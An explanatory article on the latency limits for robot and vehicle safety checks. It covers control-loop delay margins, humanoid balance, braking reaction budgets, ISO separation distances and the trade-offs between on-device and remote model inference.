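# Where robot and vehicle safety checks can run: response-time limits, on-device models and remote calls

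## What happens inside a control loop, and where does a safety check fit?

Robots and self-driving vehicles repeat a cycle called a control loop many times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings and the machine's own position, a computer program turns the measurements into a command, and motors carry it out. The program used to be hand-written code, but it is increasingly a neural network, often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements.

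Developers also want models to judge whether an action or a situation is safe. The most capable models are large, but power, heat and cost limit the computer a robot can carry. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that openly available VLAs have roughly 1 to 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The alternative is to send the sensor data to a bigger computer elsewhere and wait for the answer, but a correct warning is useless if it arrives after the collision. Whether a safety check must run on the machine itself, as is commonly claimed, depends on the check and on how much time the situation leaves for it.

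### From camera frame to motor current

In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care-home robot handing a breakable cup of coffee to an elderly resident. Suppose the arm has already extended the cup and the resident is reaching for it.

A camera captures a frame and sends it to a computer. Sensors measure the angles of the arm's joints. The policy, the program or model that chooses the machine's actions, uses the frame, the joint angles and the instruction to compute the next movements. A controller converts those movements into torques (turning forces) for each joint, the motor electronics convert the torques into currents, and the arm moves. Each step takes time, and the total time from a sensor reading to the action or verdict based on it is the latency.

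In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) timed the steps in the control loop of a two-armed robot that folds garments. They pointed the robot's camera at a screen showing a running clock while the joints swung gently back and forth, and measured each lag as a gap between clock readings or between the commanded and measured swings. The camera's timestamp was 17.7 milliseconds (ms) off the true moment of exposure, and the picture took another 32.8 ms to reach the program. The vision-language-action (VLA) model, π0.5, took 61.6 ms on a powerful desktop graphics card. The arm began to follow a command 15.3 ms after the computer issued it.

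That adds up to about 127 ms, not counting time spent preparing the data, sending it over a network or queueing. The arm is responding to where the resident's hand was an eighth of a second ago. Slightly more than half of the delay lies outside the model. Wu and colleagues cut the model's share to 22 ms, but the total would still be about 88 ms. A safety check that relies on this camera also starts 50 ms behind events, wherever its model runs.

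### Why there are loops inside loops

A model that needs 61.6 ms per answer can give about 16 answers a second, but motors need correcting far more often. *Robotic Demands on On-Board Data Processing* (Bahls, Bihler and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual solution for lightweight arms, which is to nest several control loops. The innermost loop drives the motor and repeats 20,000 to 100,000 times a second. Around it, a joint loop repeats 500 to 10,000 times a second, and the next loop out controls the hand's position in space and repeats 500 to 3,000 times a second. The rates are high because the standard mathematics of stability treats time as continuous, while a computer samples the world in steps, so the mathematics applies only if the steps are short enough.

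The rule in a joint loop is usually simple. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, give the common form:

$$\tau = K_p(q_d - q) + K_d(\dot q_d - \dot q) + g(q)$$

Here $q$ is the joint's angle, $q_d$ is its target angle, and the dotted symbols are the matching speeds. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, the next damps the motion, and $g(q)$ cancels gravity. The sum $\tau$ is the torque. Computing it takes only a few multiplications per joint, so a small processor can repeat the calculation a thousand times a second. The policy only has to supply a new target now and then, and the fast loop keeps moving the joint towards the latest one.

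Leaving out the fast loop can make a robot vibrate. In *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (2025), a learned policy that set torques directly, 200 times a second, caused too much vibration for use on real hardware. Adding a simple feedback rule that ran 40,000 times a second between the policy's outputs fixed the problem.

Humanoid robots use the same arrangement, at rates that vary widely between machines. The robot in *RAPID* (2026) computes joint targets for its whole body 50 times a second and torques 1,000 times a second. In *WB-WAM* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid receives motor commands 500 times a second, runs a motion-tracking policy 50 times a second, and carries out the large model's movements at 20 a second. The large model recomputes only after 20 of those movements, or about once a second. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid maker Figure, describes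 a faster system in which one network handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second, another turns vision into joint targets 200 times a second, and a slower one interprets scenes and language. That slow layer ran 7 to 9 times a second in the company's earlier system, according to Figure's *Helix*.

| Layer | Typical rate | Time for one cycle | Its part in handing over the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
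| Motor current and torque | 500 to 1,000 a second; up to 100,000 in the motor electronics | 2 ms or less | Holds the arm steady under the cup's weight |
| Balance and motion tracking | 50 to 1,000 a second | 1 to 20 ms | Keeps the robot upright as the arm extends |
| Learned policy | A few to 50 a second, occasionally 200 | 5 ms to a few hundred ms | Steers the cup towards the hand |
| Task planning | About one a second or slower, occasionally up to 9 | 100 ms to several seconds | Puts the coffee before the bed-making |

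People often run these layers together when they talk about how fast a robot "has to" compute. *Wrench-ACT* (2026) provides a useful test of the distinction in force control, which has a reputation for needing very high rates. The inner torque loop does need them to stay stable, but the policy around it was stable at 50 answers a second. The policy needed that speed for skill, and at slower rates the robot got worse at its task of plugging in an industrial connector. It succeeded in 80% of attempts at 50 answers a second, 36% at 30, 20% at both 15 and 5, and 12% at one. (Each of the slower settings had only 25 attempts, so the individual figures are rough.) A safety check has to finish in time to prevent harm, which can be a looser requirement or a much tighter one.

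### What counts as late

Each loop has a deadline, after which an answer is no longer useful. A real-time system is one that works correctly only if it meets its deadlines. Franka's *Minimum system and network requirements* describes the deadline for a widely used research arm, which exchanges data with an outside computer 1,000 times a second. In each cycle, the network round trip, the computer's calculation and the arm's own processing must together take less than 1 ms. If they take longer, the arm discards the command and continues its previous motion at constant acceleration or, if the computer was sending torques, repeats the last ones it received. After 20 discarded commands in a row, the arm stops.

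Average latency is almost useless for judging whether a computer is fit for this job. Suppose the computer responds in half a millisecond, except for one 25 ms pause each minute while its operating system runs another task. The pause disrupts about 25 of the minute's 60,000 cycles and stops the arm, perhaps with the cup halfway to the resident, but it raises the average latency for that minute by only about 0.005 ms.

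This is why engineers look at tail latency, the delay of the slowest responses. A common measure is the 99th percentile, or p99, the time that only 1 response in 100 exceeds. The p99 would still miss the pause in the example, which affects about 1 cycle in 2,400. How far into the tail they need to look depends on the loop's rate. If 1 answer in 100 is late, a loop running 1,000 cycles a second gets ten late answers every second, while a check that runs once a second gets one every 100 seconds, which may or may not coincide with a moment of danger.

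Jitter is variation in latency from one cycle to the next. It causes problems that a steady delay doesn't, because designers can plan around a steady delay. For example, the handover controller in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (2025) has a setting for how far ahead to forecast the hand's position. Aiming for that position offsets the lag from the arm's dynamics and the camera's limited frame rate. If the lag keeps changing, a fixed forecast will be wrong much of the time. Jitter also tends to grow with distance from the motors. Bahls and colleagues note that it increases as soon as data leaves the tightly timed wiring inside the robot for an ordinary processor, and Franka advises connecting the computer directly to the arm by cable, with no network switch in between.

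The slower layers also have deadlines, though longer ones. A policy that must answer 30 times a second has 33 ms for each answer. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) points out that testing such policies in a simulator can be misleading, because the simulator can pause while the model computes, which the real world can't do.

### Where a model can run and what it can check

A model that takes part in any of this can run in three kinds of place. On-device means on a computer that the robot or vehicle carries, as with the slow layer of Figure's original Helix. An edge server is a nearby computer, such as one in the same building, reached over a local network. The humanoid in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) works partly this way. A workstation beside the robot computes high-level commands 20 times a second and sends them over an Ethernet link, while the controller that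 keeps the robot on its feet runs on board at 100 cycles a second. An external API call goes over the internet to a model that another organisation hosts and shares among many customers. The care robot would make one if it sent a photograph of a medicine shelf to a commercial chatbot provider and asked which bottle was which. Writers often use "the cloud" for anything in a data centre, including both these shared services and servers that a robot's operator rents for itself, although the slowest responses from the two can take quite different amounts of time.

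What a check examines is separate from where it runs. A physical check uses quantities that sensors can measure, such as distance, speed or force. In a study by Bronars and colleagues, volunteers steered a Franka arm with a hand controller. The arm faulted if it broke a limit on position, speed or torque, and the attempt counted as a failure. Such a check compares a number with a limit and needs no information about what the arm is holding. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for more protection of this sort, namely a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, because it works even when the AI is wrong.

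Other checks detect whether the task in progress is failing. For the cup, the critical moment is the release. The simplest rule is to open the gripper once the force on it passes a threshold, but if the threshold is too low the robot drops cups, and if it is too high the resident has to tug. A hand that brushes the object from below can also produce the same reading as a hand lifting it away. To tell the two apart, the robot in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) moves the object slightly up and down, because a firm grip resists in both directions and a stray touch in only one. The robot updates its estimate of the contact 200 times a second, using the last second of data, and lets go only when it is 99% confident that the person can support half the object's weight and push back with half a newton in either direction. In tests with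 12 people and 30 rigid objects, the method succeeded 97.5% of the time, over 30% better than two simpler release rules.

A semantic check depends on what things mean. A cup of bleach weighs about the same as a cup of water, and the arm can deliver either one at a safe speed and with safe force. Only a check that considers the label, or whether the request is suspicious, will catch the difference. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* lists further cases, including malicious instructions and hazards that remain after the task is done, such as an appliance left in a dangerous state. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* likewise treats semantic and physical safety as separate layers, with operational safety as another, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes fall in different places.

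Physical checks are usually urgent and semantic ones usually aren't, but a semantic check becomes urgent if it happens late. A robot can establish what is in a cup before picking it up, with seconds to spare, or it can discover the bleach label when the cup is already at the resident's lips.

### Choosing an action and judging it

An evaluator is a program or model, separate from the policy's choice of action, that assesses whether an action or situation is safe. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026), one model proposes what to do, and an observer model compares the proposal with outside rules and can block it, redirect it or have the first model try again. The paper takes this idea from robotics and applies it to conversational systems, such as those for autism therapy at home. An evaluator is useful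 partly because robots make so many movements that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day.

The policy and the evaluator can run on different computers. A robot can run its policy on board and consult a remote evaluator, or receive its movements from a remote policy and check them with an on-device evaluator. When the policy is late, the robot pauses or continues with movements it has already computed (an action chunk), and usually does the task clumsily or fails. When the evaluator is late, a robot that waits for approval before acting is slowed down, while one that acts unless told to stop is unprotected until the verdict arrives.

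Most published work on latency in robots of this kind concerns the policy. *VLALagBench* (2026) relates a VLA's latency to its success at tasks. *DynamicVLA* (2026) added artificial delays of two to eight control steps after each of the policy's answers, and performance held up until the robot began to run out of movements computed in advance. Wu and colleagues scored their robot on whether it folded the garment, how long it took and how smoothly it moved. These are good measures of a policy, but they don't capture how often a warning would have arrived in time, so a remote policy that folds laundry as well as a local one is weak evidence that a remote evaluator could stop an arm before it hits someone. Conversely, one answer a second is far too slow for a policy that plugs in connectors, but an evaluator that slow could still read the label on a bottle before the robot pours from it.

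## How late can a safety check be and still prevent harm?

If a safety check comes too late, the control loop may start to oscillate, a standing robot may tip too far to recover, a vehicle may use up its braking distance, or a person may walk into an arm's path. Fairly simple physics sets the time limit in each case. With typical numbers, the limits range from about 3 ms to several seconds, and designers can extend most of them by slowing the machine down or running the check earlier.

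### Delay inside the control loop

A robot's control loop can overshoot when its corrections arrive late. The same thing happens when someone turns up the heat in a shower with a long pipe, feels no change, turns it up again and gets scalding water a few seconds later. Suppose a robot arm starts to wobble and its controller pushes against each swing. If the push arrives half a cycle late, the arm is already swinging back, and the push adds to the motion instead of opposing it.

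How much extra delay a loop can take depends on two quantities. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the loop's correction is exactly as strong as the wobble that caused it. Slower wobbles get a stronger correction and faster ones a weaker one, so a high crossover frequency means a loop that reacts quickly and stiffly. The phase margin is how much later the correction could arrive, at that frequency, before it was half a cycle behind. Engineers express it as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. Dividing the phase margin by the crossover frequency gives the delay margin, the extra delay at which the loop becomes unstable:

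$$\Delta\tau = \frac{\Delta\phi}{\omega_{cr}}$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the phase margin in radians and $\omega_{cr}$ is the crossover frequency in radians per second (2π times the figure in hertz). A phase margin of 60 degrees is a sixth of a cycle. If the crossover frequency is 5 Hz, a cycle lasts 200 ms and the delay margin is about 33 ms. At 50 Hz, the delay margin is about 3.3 ms. When a loop has several crossover frequencies, *Adaptive Control* (2024) uses the smallest of the resulting delay margins. It also recommends a delay margin of at least one sampling period, which is 1 ms for a loop that runs 1,000 times a second.

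Control loops usually start to oscillate before their phase margin reaches zero. Zhao, Paine and colleagues (2015), in *Stability and Performance Limits of Latency-Prone Distributed Feedback Controllers*, report that their simulated actuators began to oscillate once the phase margin fell below 50 degrees. By that standard, a loop with a 60-degree margin can lose only 10 degrees, which at 5 Hz is less than 6 ms of added delay.

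Zhao and colleagues also found that the effect of a delay depends on which part of the calculation is late. On a real actuator, they delayed the controller's spring-like term and its damping term, each by either 1 ms or 15 ms. Delaying the spring-like term made little difference, but delaying the damping term made the actuator oscillate, because damping supplies most of the correction near the crossover frequency. At the stiffest setting, the actuator quickly went out of control. On a wheeled robot whose central computer was 22 ms behind, the team moved the damping to small processors beside the wheels. They could then make the position control 4.7 times stiffer before the base began to vibrate, without speeding up the central computer, which had a view of the whole robot.

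The delay margin applies to any check inside the control loop. If an evaluator takes 20 ms to approve each torque command before it goes to the motors, it adds 20 ms to the loop's delay. If the loop's delay margin is only 3.3 ms, the arm will oscillate out of control even if the evaluator approves every command.

A slow check can't make the arm shake if it runs alongside the control loop and interrupts only to veto a movement, because commands still reach the motors at the usual rate while it works. It may still let the arm hit something. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) gives the mathematical reason that the arm stays steady: a system that is stable by itself has no maximum tolerable delay, because a controller that does nothing will keep it stable. When the check isn't vetoing a movement, it is such a controller for an arm that already holds itself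 steady.

Some evaluators adjust the motion continuously instead of permitting or forbidding it. These can safely run on a remote model if their corrections are gentle enough. For example, a remote model might set the speed of a robot following a nurse down a corridor, adding 1 m/s for every metre by which the gap is too long and subtracting 1 m/s for every metre by which it is too short. If the robot changes speed instantly, this loop has a phase margin of 90 degrees and a crossover frequency of 1 radian per second (0.16 Hz). Its delay margin, the delay at which it becomes unstable, is therefore about 1.6 seconds. Doubling the correction per metre would halve that margin.

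### How fast a standing robot falls

An arm bolted to a table can stop and hold its position, but a humanoid that stops correcting its balance falls over. The simplest model of the fall is an inverted pendulum, with all the body's mass at the top of a light rod that pivots at the ankle. The further the body leans, the harder gravity tips it, so the tilt grows exponentially:

$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0\, e^{t\sqrt{g/l}}$$

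For a rod of length $l$ = 1 m, with gravity $g$ at 9.8 m/s², the time constant $\sqrt{l/g}$ is about 0.32 seconds. Once a fall is under way, the tilt grows about 1.4-fold in 100 ms and 4.8-fold in 500 ms. A lean of 2 degrees becomes 2.7 degrees after the shorter delay and 9.6 after the longer one. (A body that starts to lean from complete rest is slower at first, and its tilt grows by 5% in 100 ms and 2.5-fold in 500 ms.)

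The same exponential limits any controller's performance. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) analyses a person balancing a stick on one palm. It proves that, at the worst frequency, any controller must magnify measurement errors by at least $e^{p\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the total delay and $p$ is the rate at which the stick falls, roughly $\sqrt{g/l}$ for a light stick. With a 1 m pendulum and a 500 ms delay, a 1 cm error in locating the top can become at least 4.8 cm of sway. As the delay grows, the sway increases until the robot can't step or push hard enough to contain it, so there is no single delay at which balance suddenly becomes impossible.

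Short bodies fall faster than tall ones, so a small legged robot needs a quicker balance loop than a tall one. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay in balancing a stick. At that delay, the smallest possible magnification is about 2.6 for a 1 m pendulum and 6.5 for a 25 cm one.

They also suggest an experiment that shows why a fast loop helps. If you hold your head still and shake your hand in front of your eyes, the hand blurs, but it blurs much less if you hold it still and shake your head at the same rate. The eye muscles are the same in both cases, but tracking a moving hand depends on vision, which is slow, while a fast reflex driven by the inner ear compensates for head movements.

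The balance limit applies to the loop that keeps a legged robot upright and to any check inside that loop. A remote check can't safely stop a standing humanoid by cutting power to its motors, because the robot would fall and could hit someone nearby. Instead, it has to trigger a stopping movement that the on-device balance controller carries out. The remote check can take longer than 0.32 seconds, as long as the robot keeps its balance in the meantime.

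### The reaction-time budget for braking

Vehicles have a different limit, because they need distance to stop. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, derive it for a vehicle heading towards a stationary obstacle. At speed $v_0$ the vehicle covers $v_0\tau$ metres during a delay of $\tau$ seconds, and another $v_0^2/2a$ metres while braking at a deceleration of $a$. To avoid a collision, the two together must be less than the available distance $s$:

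$$v_0\tau + \frac{v_0^2}{2a} < s$$

Dividing by $v_0$ gives the reaction-time budget, the longest delay after which an intervention can still prevent the harm:

$$\tau < \frac{s}{v_0} - \frac{v_0}{2a}$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph (26.8 m/s) with 60 m available to stop, and its brakes can slow it at 7 m/s². The first term is 2.24 seconds and the second is 1.92, which leaves a budget of about 0.32 seconds. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 5 m/s², the braking distance alone is 72 m, so the budget is negative and no computer, on board or remote, is fast enough to prevent the crash.

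After the time budget for avoiding a collision has run out, a faster check can still make the crash less severe. On the wet road, a car that brakes with no delay hits the obstacle at about 24 mph. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it hits at about 32 mph, with two-thirds more energy.

The time budget must cover every delay before the brakes take effect, including the camera's lag and the time it takes to detect the obstacle, which Sharma and colleagues treat as a separate delay. In their driving simulations, a larger model on a remote server detected the obstacle almost 20 m sooner than a smaller one on the vehicle's own computer. A vehicle at 60 mph takes about 0.75 seconds to travel 20 m, more than twice the whole budget in the dry-road example. A better model can therefore save more time by detecting obstacles sooner than it loses by running remotely. But when the researchers raised the network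 delay to between 55 and 65 ms, a truck at high speed, which needs a long distance to stop, braked too late.

The formula is somewhat optimistic, because real brakes take time to reach full force. It also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. A car following another needs a different calculation, because the car in front also travels some distance before it stops.

This budget applies to checks for obstacles in the path of any moving machine, including slow ones. A hospital delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s, with 2 m in which to stop and a gentle deceleration of 1 m/s², has a budget of 0.58 seconds. That is longer than the car's budget but too short for a check that takes a second.

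### How far away a person must be

Unlike a stationary obstacle in the road, a worker may be walking towards the robot while it moves towards them. Safety standards therefore convert delay into a minimum distance between the robot and the worker.

ISO 13855 covers the placing of light curtains, pressure mats and other devices that detect people near machinery. In its current edition, ISO (2024), the International Organization for Standardization, defines the separation distance as the minimum that prevents any part of the body from reaching the danger before the dangerous motion ends. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

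$$S = K \times T + D_{DS} + Z$$

$K$ is the speed of approach, set at 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm. $T$ is the overall response time, from when the sensor responds until the machine is safe. $D_{DS}$ is how far a body part can get past the sensor before the sensor responds, and $Z$ is a supplement for other factors. At walking speed, every extra tenth of a second in $T$ means the sensor must be another 16 cm from the machine.

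Robots need more terms because they move too. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, dealt with people and industrial robots sharing a workspace. ISO (2025) has since moved most of its requirements into ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, where a mandatory annex covers the separation distance. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods…*, set out the earlier specification's version:

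$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The table shows the sum for a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot approaching at 1 m/s. The shorter reaction time, 0.1 seconds, and the stopping time, 0.43 seconds, come from a robot in *Safe physical HRI* (2019). The other column adds 0.4 seconds to the reaction time. The braking distance assumes constant deceleration.

| Term | What it covers | Robot reacts in 0.1 s | Robot reacts in 0.5 s |
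|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 0.85 m | 1.49 m |
| $S_r$ | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot's movement while braking | 0.22 m | 0.22 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can get past the sensor before it responds | Depends on the sensor | Same |
| $Z_d$, $Z_r$ | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Depends on the equipment | Same |
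| Total before $C$, $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ (rounded) | | 1.16 m | 2.20 m |

The extra 0.4 seconds adds about 1 m, because the gap closes at 2.6 m/s (2.6 × 0.4 = 1.04). A faster robot pays more for the same delay. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) works out the distance for the UR10e, a common industrial arm, at its top speed of 5 m/s. With a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 5 cm, the answer is 23.6 cm, leaving out the sensor's contribution. Another 0.4 seconds of delay would add 2.64 m. (The 5 cm looks too small, since an arm that slowed evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 100 ms would travel 25 cm.)

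The arithmetic is the same wherever the computer is. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) counts edge or cloud processing as part of the time needed to detect a worker, and adds it to the robot's reaction and stopping times. If a remote check is slower, it needs more floor space.

Local models can also require a robot to keep a large distance from people. Bricher and Müller ran several neural networks that locate people in camera images on a desktop graphics card. To find the worst delay, they had the robot's controller flash a light bulb and timed how long the robot took to slow down. The longest delays came when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. Any check that samples its surroundings at intervals can be delayed in the same way, so one that takes a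 second per answer can be almost two seconds behind events. In Bricher and Müller's system, latency increased the separation distance by up to about 1.4 m, which a person at walking pace covers in nearly 0.9 seconds.

A sensor with coarse resolution can increase the required separation distance as much as a slow computer can. For light curtains, Bricher and Müller give the intrusion distance $C$ as eight times the amount by which the smallest detectable object exceeds 14 mm. A curtain that can reliably detect objects no smaller than 40 mm therefore adds 208 mm, as much as 80 ms of delay would add in the table's example.

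The separation distance governs physical checks that keep an industrial robot from striking a worker, but the standards for it don't cover many of the people whom general-purpose robots will meet. ISO 10218-2 excludes healthcare, household robots and places open to the public, so it doesn't apply to a robot serving coffee in a care home. ISO 13855 covers only people aged 14 and over and doesn't account for running, jumping or falling. The same physics applies in those cases, but the distance needed is often longer. If a child ran at 3 m/s towards the robot described in the table, the extra 0.4 seconds would add 1.6 m to the separation distance.

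### Trading speed and distance for time

Designers can also use the separation formula in reverse. Instead of asking how far away people must be, *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) and *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) take the current distance $S$ and work out how fast the robot may approach. If the robot brakes at a steady deceleration $a_s$, reacts in $T_r$ seconds and faces a person approaching at $v_h$, the top speed is

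$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_sT_r)^2 + 2a_s(S - C)} - a_sT_r - v_h$$

where $C$ now stands for all the sensing errors together. The next table gives the result for a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a sensing allowance of 0.2 m.

| Reaction time | Top speed with the person 2 m away | Top speed with the person 4 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.56 m/s | 2.80 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.77 m/s | 1.96 m/s |
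| 1 s | 0.12 m/s | 1.17 m/s |
| 2 s | Must already be still | 0.22 m/s |

A check that takes a second is nearly useless at 2 m, because it would slow the robot to a crawl. At 4 m the robot can still move at a slow walking pace. Many factories slow the robot in steps as people approach. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the robot runs at full speed while people are in an outer zone, slows when they enter a middle zone and stops when they enter the inner one. Working closer to people requires faster and more detailed sensing. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), some methods let a robot keep moving with a person only about 0.2 m away. These methods need continuous measurements of the person's position, and they calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach in the time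 available.

A robot can also slow down enough that a collision would be harmless. ISO/TS 15066 permits contact if the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body. Bricher and Müller's robot drops to such a speed when someone comes close, instead of stopping, so they leave the braking term out of their sum. When the task was tightening screws on an engine block, their best method finished over 15% sooner than with a laser scanner and up to 35% sooner than a robot that always moved slowly. The network with the best result was one of the slower ones, but it located individual body parts more precisely. Bricher and Müller tested a single task with one person, and they don't present the system as certified or ready for use.

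When a robot moves slowly enough that a collision would be harmless, there is almost no deadline for preventing one. The remaining danger comes from what the robot is holding, such as a knife or a pan of hot oil, and is mostly a matter for semantic checks.

Slowing down has an even larger effect on vehicles, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 60 mph the dry-road budget was 0.32 seconds. At 30 mph, with the same brakes and the same 60 m, it is 3.5 seconds, about eleven times as long. But a vehicle that always drove slowly enough to consult a remote model would be little use as transport and might be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

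### Checking before the robot moves

The easiest way to gain time is often to start the check sooner. For a plan with several steps, the time available is the time until the first step that can't be undone, minus the time the robot needs to stop. Suppose a care robot picks up a bottle, carries it 6 m at 0.5 m/s and pours from it. If the robot photographs the label as it grips the bottle, it has 12 seconds before it arrives. Even if stopping takes half a second, a remote model has more than 11 seconds to return a warning that the bottle contains bleach. A check on the instruction can start before the robot moves, and then a slow answer only makes the resident wait.

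Some physical checks can start early too. In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023) loaded a copy of the robot's program into the computer that monitored its distance from people. The computer could then calculate where the arm was about to go instead of extrapolating from its recent motion, so it only had to predict the person's movements. This works for an arm that follows a fixed program. If a learned policy instead chooses the arm's next movements from fresh camera images, the monitor can look ahead only as far as the movements the policy has already computed.

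An early result is useful only while it remains true. A bottle's contents are unlikely to change between the shelf and the cup, so a label check from ten seconds ago is nearly as good as a new one. A check that the path is clear goes out of date much faster, because a person can walk 0.8 m into the path in half a second. Semantic checks can often take seconds because they tend to concern facts that last. But when a semantic hazard appears mid-movement, such as a toddler reaching up for the pan the robot is carrying, the evaluator can't start early and has to return a result within the same fraction of a second as a physical check.

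## Is a remote model slower than one on the machine?

A remote model often answers sooner than one on the robot. The request has to cross a network, but the remote computer can be several times faster, and with a large model this usually saves more time than the network adds. However, a remote model's slowest answers can take far longer than its typical ones, and a safety check has to be designed for those too.

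### Where the time goes in a remote call

Suppose a robot sends a picture to a remote model and waits for a verdict. The delay has five parts:

$$T = T_{\text{capture}} + T_{\text{compress}} + T_{\text{network}} + T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{model}}$$

The network term covers the trip in both directions. The last term is inference, which means running a trained model on new data. An on-device model avoids the compression and network terms, but it may still have to queue if it shares the robot's processor with other programs.

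The table gives an example of each part. The camera figure comes from Wu and colleagues' garment-folding robot. Sharma and colleagues measured the network by sending small images to an Amazon data centre in Los Angeles over city Wi-Fi and 5G, and also timed the obstacle detector. The other figures come from *Offload or Overload* by Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), a Microsoft and UC Berkeley study. They are for an A100, an older data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

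| Part of the delay | Example | Does an on-device model have it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the image and passing it to the program | 50 ms | Yes |
| Compressing the image | Depends on the hardware | No |
| Network, both directions | 22 ms typically, 55 to 65 ms when slow | No |
| Queue | None on a server with one user; about 47 ms for a VLA that shares a GPU with a mapping program | Only if programs share the processor |
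| Model | 29 ms for an obstacle detector, about 60 ms for a VLA, 1.2 s for a short written answer | Yes, and it usually takes longer |

Sending the image can be the slowest part if the robot doesn't compress it. An uncompressed colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels is about 0.92 megabytes. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), a modelling study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, assumes upload speeds of 560 megabits a second (Mbps) for Wi-Fi 6, 80 for 5G and 19 for 4G. At those speeds, the picture takes 13, 92 and 388 ms to send. If the robot first compresses it to 20 kilobytes, the size of the images in Sharma and colleagues' measurements, it takes 0.3, 2 and 8 ms. The reply, a verdict or a list of joint movements, is a few kilobytes at most.

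Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) point out in *Where Does a Robot Think*, an industry analysis, that noisy images compress badly. A camera produces a grainier picture in a dark bedroom than in a bright kitchen, so the same check over the same connection may take longer in the dark. They also warn that a moving robot loses time when it switches between Wi-Fi access points or from Wi-Fi to 5G, which a delivery robot in a hospital could do many times a day.

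### Braking with a remote detector

Sharma and colleagues tested remote computing on the emergency braking task described in the previous section. In a driving simulator, a car, a truck and a motorcycle each approached a stationary obstacle at 20, 40 and 60 mph, with a camera taking ten frames a second. The on-device detector ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles. The "cloud" detector ran on a graphics card in a server with no other users, and the researchers added network delays based on their Los Angeles measurements.

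The remote system was faster, even though it ran a larger model. Its detector took 29 ms and the median network delay added 22 ms, for a total of 51 ms, while the detector on the vehicle took 95 ms. With the same medium-sized detector in both places, the remote total would have been 43 ms, compared with 95 ms on the vehicle.

The remote system's faster response explains little of its advantage in braking, though. At 60 mph, a vehicle covers about 1.2 m in the 44 ms between the two answers, but the remote system detected the obstacle almost 20 m earlier. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from its larger model, which was better at recognising small, distant objects.

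The vehicle could also have run the larger model. The model took 126 ms on the Orin, and the researchers ruled it out because they required an answer within 100 ms, before the next frame arrived. If the vehicle had used it and skipped some frames, it would presumably have recognised the obstacle from about the same distance as the server did. Its answers would have come 75 ms later than the server's, during which a vehicle at 60 mph travels 2 m, and the skipped frames would have added a few metres more. The vehicle could therefore have gained much of the 20 m without a network.

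The paper's mathematics makes a stronger case for remote computing than its simulations do. It estimates the time a frame spends waiting and being processed as

$$T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{model}} = \frac{\tau}{1 - F\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the processing time for one frame and $F$ is the number of frames per second. For the vehicle's detector, that is 0.095 / (1 − 0.95), or 1.9 seconds. For the server, it is about 41 ms. On those figures, the remote system would be faster over any network with a delay below about 1.86 seconds, which includes almost any working connection.

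But the formula describes requests that arrive at random and take random amounts of time. Camera frames arrive at regular intervals. If a frame arrives every 100 ms and takes 95 ms to process, the computer finishes each one 5 ms before the next arrives, so no queue forms and the delay stays at 95 ms. The remote system is then faster only if the network takes less than 66 ms (95 − 29).

The simulations match this simpler sum. When the researchers raised the network delay to 55–65 ms, the remote total was 84–94 ms, and the vehicles received the brake command at almost the same points as with the on-device detector.

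The formula does show a real weakness of the on-device system, which has only 5 ms to spare. If the processor overheats and each frame takes 110 ms, the detector falls another 10 ms behind with every frame and is a second behind after ten seconds. A program can avoid this by discarding waiting frames and processing the newest one. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, a little extra work on the Orin raised its latency to 100–150 ms. The server slowed much less, even with up to ten other copies of the detector running on it.

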